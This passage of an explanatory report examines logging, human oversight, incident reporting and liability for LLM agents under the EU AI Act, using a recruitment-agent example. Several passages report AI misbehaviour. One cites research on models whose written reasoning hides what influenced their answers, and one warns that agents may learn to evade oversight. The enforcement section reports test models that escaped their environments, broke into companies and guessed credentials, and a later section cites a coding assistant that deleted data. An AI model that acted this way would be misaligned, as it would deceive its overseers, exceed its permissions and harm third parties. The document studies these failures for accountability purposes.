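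Six months can be too short. An applicant in France, for example, has five years to sue for discrimination. But the logs contain personal data, which data protection law does not allow companies to keep longer than necessary. An employer could delete the CVs early and keep only the scores and times, but then no one could repeat the assessment. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but they often cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

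### A usable log of one rejection

Suppose that at 14:03 the recruitment agent rejects an applicant with seven years of payroll experience. A log that lets someone investigate the rejection might contain the following.

| Part of the log | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original CV, the text the agent extracted from it and the job requirements | Did the agent read what the applicant sent? |
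| Versions | The exact language model, its settings, version 3.2 of the instructions and the version of each tool | Had the provider tested this version? |
| Memory | A copy of the notes the agent loaded, including one about a manager who turned down two career changers | Could earlier tasks have influenced the result? |
| Tool calls | 13:58, open CV: page 1 read, page 2 timed out. 13:59, save score. 14:03, send email | What did the agent do, in what order, and what failed? |
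| Output | A score of 41 out of 100, rank 212 of 400 and the text of the email | What did the agent decide and tell the applicant? |
| Approvals | At 14:02 a named recruiter approved 390 rejections after 50 seconds, on a screen that displayed scores but no CVs | Did a person have a real chance to intervene? |

An investigator could see that the agent never read the second page of the CV, where the applicant described her payroll work, and that the recruiter had no practical way of noticing this.

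Ordinary logs often leave out approvals. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, and so misses the unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight that cause many serious failures. The argument is persuasive for this rejection, since a log without the last row would make the recruiter's approval look like a considered decision. The appliedAI Institute also recommends recording users' changes and defining who may access the logs.

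The log must also be hard to falsify. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and documented memory updates among the conditions for accountability. One common method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who later alters the 13:58 entry changes every fingerprint after it. This protects the log only if an outside party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the company could recalculate the whole chain.

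### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. The entry for this applicant might be "insufficient payroll experience", a sensible conclusion from page 1 alone. But the text may not reflect the real cause of the rejection, which Syed and colleagues list as one of the transparency failures of agents.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but an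 investigator cannot assume that an agent's explanation is complete.

Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish narratives that rationalise an outcome from explanations that people can test. With a full log, the software company can test an explanation by restoring the model, instructions and memory from that afternoon and assessing the applicant 20 times without page 2, then 20 times with it. Suppose the agent shortlists her once without the page and 16 times with it. If removing the note about career changers barely changes either result, the missing page is the likely cause.

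The company can do this only while the same model is available. Developers regularly retire old models, so the company should run the test soon after a complaint or secure longer access by contract.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 is meant to let people prevent harm while a system is in use, whereas logs help after the event. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system.

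The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. These measures do not have to require a person to approve every decision. The Act requires such confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Data protection law separately restricts decisions that involve no human.

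The stop function has to halt the system "in a safe state". If a recruiter presses stop after the agent has sent 150 of 390 rejections, the agent should send nothing more and leave a list of the applicants it has already notified. Without that list, the agent could send duplicates after a restart or leave 240 applicants with no reply.

The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the IAPP's view, an organisational chart does not prove any of this. Better evidence would name the reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention and whom to contact about a serious problem. Since the European Union's 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they must take measures to support it. The duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

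AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has published a guideline on applying Article 14. The European Commission must also write guidelines on the article, and the 2026 amendment extended them to the deployer's duties in Article 26. It will still be difficult to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which require more resources and depend on the setting.

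An employer could run a small test by adding known errors to the cases its recruiter reviews. If the recruiter catches 28 of 40 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 70 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between about 55 and 82 per cent. The employer would learn far more from this imprecise estimate than from a signed oversight policy.

### Choosing when a person checks

A person can approve an action before it happens, monitor the agent while it works or review its decisions afterwards. Prior approval offers the best protection if the person checks each action. But at two minutes per CV, a recruiter would need 13 hours to check 390 rejections, which would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. A button that approves all 390 at once saves the time but provides almost no oversight. Syed and colleagues identify approval fatigue as a particular weakness of agents that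 keep asking for permission.

Approval therefore works best for a small number of actions that are hard to undo. The agent can open a CV without asking, but it should not delete an applicant's record or send a rejection without approval. The provider can also make more actions reversible. If the software holds each rejection email for 48 hours, the recruiter can cancel it before the applicant sees it.

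The software company should not rely on telling the model to ask for approval, because instructions alone cannot guarantee that an agent stays within human oversight. Nannini and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. They also treat limiting an agent's access rights through controls outside the model as a central cybersecurity problem. For the recruitment agent, the email tool could require a code that only the recruiter's screen can generate before it sends a rejection.

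Live monitoring takes less time because software watches the agent and alerts a person to unusual events, such as an unreadable page or a sudden rise in rejections. But it also raises false alarms. Suppose 1 run in 100 goes wrong, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of the bad runs and 5 per cent of the good ones. In 10,000 runs it produces 95 real alerts and 495 false ones, so about one alert in six is real. A recruiter who has dismissed five false alerts may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. An agent can also send hundreds of emails before anyone responds to an alert, so a serious alert should pause the agent automatically.

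Review after the fact takes the least work, and it can reveal patterns across many vacancies. But a sample easily misses individual mistakes. If six of the 390 rejections are wrongful and the recruiter rereads 40 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six is only 48 per cent. The vacancy may also be filled by the time the recruiter finds a mistake.

For the recruitment agent, the employer could sensibly hold the rejections, pause when there is an alert, and have a person reread a random sample before the emails go out. It could then use later reviews to look for patterns that aren't visible in a single case.

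### Automation bias and the "liability sponge"

All of these methods depend on people disagreeing with the agent when it is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, give reason to doubt that they will.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people who screened CVs for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. Participants who worked alone, or with recommendations that had no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were online volunteers, and professional recruiters with more at stake might do better.

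Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

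Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a law, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between provider and deployer. They argue that the focus on providers neglects causes in the workplace, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, the recruiter who approved 390 rejections in 50 seconds might have been aware of automation bias but had no time to open the CVs.

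The legal scholar Melanie Fink argues that a human overseer in this position can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a similar effect a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the example, the software company could point to the recruiter's approval, and the employer could discipline the recruiter.

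The Act places its duties on companies. The employer must give the overseer authority and support, so an employer that allows 50 seconds for 390 decisions may itself be in breach. This protects the recruiter from the regulator, but a manager may still blame them. A log that contains only the recruiter's name and the word "approved" would support the manager's case, while one that also records the missing CVs and the time available would support a case against the people who designed the process.

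Removing the overseer would leave applicants worse off, since nobody could notice a strange failure or stop the agent, but this justifies only oversight that works. A practitioner quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, proposed in 2022 that government agencies should have to produce evidence that people can perform the planned oversight before the agencies adopt an algorithm. The same requirement would suit private employers, who could meet it, for example, by testing whether overseers catch planted errors.

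### Monitoring by the employer and the provider

The employer has to monitor the agent in line with the provider's instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must suspend use if it has reason to think that the agent, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

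Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act obliged the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main high-risk duties begin for providers of recruitment agents.

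The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system. For the recruitment agent, these records would miss the most important errors, because a recruiter who sees only the ten shortlisted candidates can override a wrongful inclusion but not a wrongful rejection. The override rate could be close to zero while the agent rejects dozens of good applicants. The provider's plan should therefore require employers to review some rejected CVs and pass on complaints.

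Some patterns appear only across many vacancies. Suppose 60 of 400 applicants are over 50 and none of them reaches a shortlist of ten. If age had no influence, this would still happen about one time in five. Across 20 such vacancies, however, an average of 30 of the 200 shortlisted people would be over 50. If only 12 are, chance is a very poor explanation, and the provider would then have to find out whether differences in qualifications explain the gap.

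Checking for ethnic bias is harder because employers rarely hold the necessary data and the law strictly protects it. The 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Of these harms, a recruitment agent is most likely to cause the last, for example by discriminating on grounds of sex or age.

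Losing one page of a CV would probably not qualify, because a random mistake is not in itself unlawful discrimination. The same fault could qualify if it mainly affected applicants with disabilities who use a particular document format. DLA Piper reports that companies have criticised many terms in the definition as vague.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

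| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. If the software company's agent discriminates against women in five countries, the company may have only two days to report it. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the employer instead.

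These deadlines suit sudden events better than discrimination, which becomes visible gradually. It is unclear whether the company becomes "aware" when an analyst first notices too few older candidates, when a statistical test confirms the gap or when lawyers conclude that it is illegal. Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of the rule, which requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

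After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could breach this rule by letting the recruitment agent keep working, because the agent may overwrite the note that caused the problem. The company should pause the agent and copy its memory, instructions and logs before starting a repair.

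The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, such as a recall. It must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. Since the 2026 amendment, these bodies obtain the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. Also under the amendment, a company or corporate group that develops both the language model and the agent now generally reports to the AI Office. The software company in the example rents its model from someone else, so it reports to the national authority.

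### Guidance and start date

The European Commission had to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft with a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. They are reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the document as a draft on a page that includes the Act's new dates.

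Sources also disagree about when the reporting duty begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the recruitment agent. The 2026 amendment supports the earlier date, because it postponed three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so until they apply there is arguably no high-risk recruitment agent to report on. The later date therefore seems more convincing, though a cautious provider would already prepare to report.

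Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### What developers disclose to the public

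Under Article 73, incident reports go to authorities, but no one is required to publish them. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to disclose. Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined these disclosures for 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the agents' technical and safety features using public information and correspondence with developers.

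The index lists no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so the index measures disclosure, not safety. This distinction matters less to an employer choosing a product, who cannot consider unpublished tests unless the developer agrees to share them.

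## Who is responsible for an agent, and who pays for harm

The recruitment agent never read the second page of the payroll specialist's application, and at least three companies contributed to the resulting rejection. The model developer trained a language model that does not reliably detect missing pages. The software company built an agent that keeps scoring applications after a tool times out, and the employer gave its recruiter 50 seconds to approve 390 rejections. Each can truthfully say that the mistake would not have reached the applicant if one of the others had done better.

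In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to find anyone responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Many software contracts still do both.

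### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no one may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the common view in moral theory that people are responsible for an event only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias thought society had to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

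His premise about prediction is too strong for most agents. The software company knows from its tests roughly how many applicants its agent will wrongly reject next month, though not which ones, and it chose to sell the agent knowing this. A brewery can't predict which of its bottles will burst either, and hardly anyone thinks that excuses it. His argument still applies to an agent whose error rate drifts, because the company then doesn't know even roughly how many applicants will be wrongly rejected.

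The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that a gap would result from human choices about responsibility, not from the complexity of the machines. The law has long made such choices in advance. In many countries, a dog's keeper pays for even an unforeseeable bite, because the keeper chose to have the dog and can buy insurance. This rule settles who pays, but a careful keeper is not to blame for the bite. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) therefore distinguish several responsibility gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability, and warn against remedies that address only one. For example, an applicant who receives €1,000 from an insurer may still not know why the agent rejected her.

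### Accountability to a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the forum can ask questions and pass judgement and the actor may face consequences. A court or a regulator can be a forum, but the readers of a developer's safety report usually don't qualify because they can judge the report but cannot make the developer answer questions.

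Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi developed a similar account for AI in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023). They think accountability requires a recognised authority, the power to interrogate, and some limit on the power of whoever has to answer. Any arrangement must also settle seven things: its context, its range, who answers, to which forum, by what standards, through what process and with what implications. They distinguish four goals: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. For example, an employer that stores every log but never reads them may achieve compliance without oversight.

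Under both accounts, an outsider can check which forum is entitled to question each company behind an agent and what that forum can do if the company's answer is poor.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the AI system, each with its own duties. For the recruitment agent, the duties divide as follows.

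| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | The AI Office |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, test and document the agent, assess its conformity and correct faults | The national market surveillance authority |
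| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and inform applicants | The national authority and, to a limited extent, the applicant |

In the case of the rejected payroll specialist, the software company would be responsible for an agent that ignored a timeout, and the employer would be responsible for the 50 seconds. The model developer would probably have breached nothing, because the Act does not require its model to detect missing pages. The developer has to give the software company enough information about the model's abilities and limits to build a safe product.

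If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects the applicant, Article 86 gives her the right to have the employer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the national authority under Article 85. In Bovens's terms, she can ask one question, but someone else must judge the answer and impose any consequences. Article 86 gives her no right to question the software company, which is much more likely to know what happened.

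The division of responsibility also depends on the companies' cooperation. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A large model developer can mostly dictate the terms to a small software company.

### When an employer becomes a provider

The roles can change after the sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

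A staffing agency that sells the recruitment agent under its own name becomes the provider, although its contract with the software company may allocate the duties differently. An employer that replaces the agent's language model with a cheaper one could also become the provider, because the change may count as a substantial modification. The same could happen to an employer that uses an office assistant to rank CVs when the assistant was sold only for scheduling and correspondence.

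The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. The original provider must normally cooperate and share the necessary information, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer with the office assistant would then have to document a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. In practice, Article 25 nearly forbids this use, though a manager who uploads CVs to the assistant may not know that.

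Responsibility for behavioural drift is harder to assign. The software company designed the memory that led the agent in Lyon to reject career changers, but the employer's staff supplied what went into it. If the result is a substantial modification, either company can argue that the other made it. It is usually better to hold the software company responsible, because it decided what the agent may store and could have limited it. The case for holding the employer responsible is stronger if the employer switched off such a limit.

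### The Code of Practice and the model developer

Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

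Thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

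The safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they set a measurable limit in advance, test the model and release it only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also submit a report on the model to the AI Office, a step that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes as mandatory before release.

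The company chooses the limit it has to meet, as with Article 9's thresholds for high-risk systems. The code's main safeguard is evaluation by independent outsiders. A developer can skip this evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Showing similar safety usually requires detailed information about both models, so a developer will mostly compare a new model with its own earlier one.

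Signatories must file a first incident report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and fifteen days of other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outside the developer's control.

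The code was not meant to protect one applicant from a bad ranking, because a single wrongful rejection is not a systemic risk. Discrimination by a model used in thousands of hiring products might become one. The code's transparency chapter can help the software company more directly, since under it a developer answers necessary requests for further information within 14 days.

### Four risk responsibilities inside one company

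The problem of many hands also exists inside a developer with thousands of employees. Commitment 8 of the code addresses it by dividing the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The examples in the right-hand column are based on the code.

| Responsibility | Task | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
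| Risk ownership | Manage the risks that a model creates, including the response to incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer with no role in developing products |
| Risk assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment through its wording, legal context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which contains the four responsibilities, because companies most need clarification there, and includes a detailed checklist. Measure 8.2 requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have staff, money, information and computing power. Measure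 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture.

Separating ownership of risks from monitoring matters because a head of product who wants to release a model has a motive to find its risks acceptable. Resources matter too, because a chief risk officer with no computing budget could do little about this. Developers describe the allocation of responsibilities in a document they give the AI Office, so the regulator can check whether each one is assigned. It is much harder to check whether the risk officer has ever managed to delay a release. The public sees even less, because the code requires developers to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

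### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, require corrective measures and restrict access to the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

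The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistle-blowers and companies that build on other companies' models. The software company could use the last of these if the model's developer withheld documentation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

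By then, several agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

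OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know by November how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

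On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Incident reporting has already failed at least once. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged it was missing a report from OpenAI about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report existed in May, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

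### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. The Commission, however, maintains that the duty to manage systemic risks lasts from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

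The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, because a developer that assessed the risk of losing control only after release would learn of an escape too late. The reading fits less naturally when the developer never releases the model, since the exemption seems to describe exactly that case. A court could reconcile the reading with the exemption by treating the model's escape as evidence about how the developer manages risk for the related models it sells.

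The sanctions have a similar limit. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a strong threat against a product with millions of European users, but a model that was only in testing cannot be recalled. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He would rather know which powers can prevent the next incident, and suggests restricting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem.

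The software company and the employer answer to national authorities, which are less ready than the AI Office. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the Act caps fines using the same two figures as for model providers, but for a small company the lower one applies. A software company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

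### Compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public funds, so an injured person needs her own claim to get compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim against the makers of defective products, expressly including software, without proving that the maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

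Suppose a family buys an agent in 2027 to tidy its cloud storage, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers foreseeable use, relevant safety requirements and the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. The family would argue that nobody expects a tidying agent to delete originals without asking.

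Most of the evidence is on the maker's servers. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of the agent's tool calls, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can still order disclosure of evidence that contains them.

The directive then makes proof easier through presumptions, which the maker can rebut. A court presumes a defect if:

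- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The family then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. This is useful in claims about LLM agents, because an expert may be able to show that an agent deleted the files but not explain why.

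The family can sue the company that made the agent and the maker of a defective component, which arguably includes the developer of the language model. If both are liable, the family can claim the full sum from either, and the two companies have to divide it between themselves. A contract term that excludes liability to the family has no effect.

### The defence that nobody could have known

A maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the revised directive, this must hold for as long as the product was under the maker's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a maker's own ignorance is no defence. Under some conditions, member states may exclude this defence for certain products.

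This largely answers whether unpredictability excuses a provider. Researchers and companies have known for years that LLM agents sometimes delete things they should keep, as Replit's coding assistant did. The maker of the household agent could argue that no test would have revealed this particular deletion, but the general defect was discoverable, and a confirmation step before each deletion would have prevented the damage. The defence could still succeed for a new kind of failure.

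A maker also escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under the maker's control. A company that continues to update its agent can therefore still be liable for defects that arise after release.

Another defence concerns products that never reached the market. Gori mentioned to Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. For the escaped test models, examining what the company did seems much better, because only the developer could have built a more secure test environment.

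### Which losses count

The directive compensates only certain kinds of harm, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Harm caused by an agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury, or psychological harm that a doctor recognises as a medical condition | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, except to the defective product itself |
| Deletion of a family's photographs | Yes, for example the cost of restoring them |
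| Deletion of an employer's applicant database | No, because the data serve a professional purpose |
| A break-in at a company such as Hugging Face | No, because a company cannot claim |
| A lost chance of a job | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |

The family may get less than it hopes. It has suffered no material loss if a free backup exists. If the photographs are gone for good, whether the family can claim for their sentimental value depends on national law. However, the new directive sets no minimum claim, whereas the 1985 directive excluded the first 500 ecus (roughly €500) of property damage.

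The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mention pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability on their own. These are the harms a recruitment agent is most likely to cause. An applicant could claim for depression if she can prove that a wrongful rejection caused it, but probably not for the rejection itself.

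Claimants also depend on national legislators, because a directive takes effect through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt them. If a state is late, claimants cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

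### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it later withdrew it. Business groups had called the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, who led the work on it in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

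The business groups' argument holds for bodily injury and damaged property, which the product rules cover, but not for the rejected applicant. The proposal would have given her access to the software company's logs, but she would still have had to prove fault, and national law would have had to recognise her loss.

Her remaining options depend on why the agent rejected her. If she suspects discrimination and can establish facts that suggest it, EU law requires the employer to disprove it. Such facts are hard for an outsider to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that if an employer refuses to provide any information, a court may count that refusal against it.

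Data protection law offers more for a lost page. The applicant could argue that the employer judged her on inaccurate personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for financial and other damage. She would have to prove actual damage, since the Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. In 2025 the court held that people affected by a fully automated decision may demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. It is open to dispute whether that rule covers this rejection, because a recruiter spent 50 seconds approving it.

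### Early court cases

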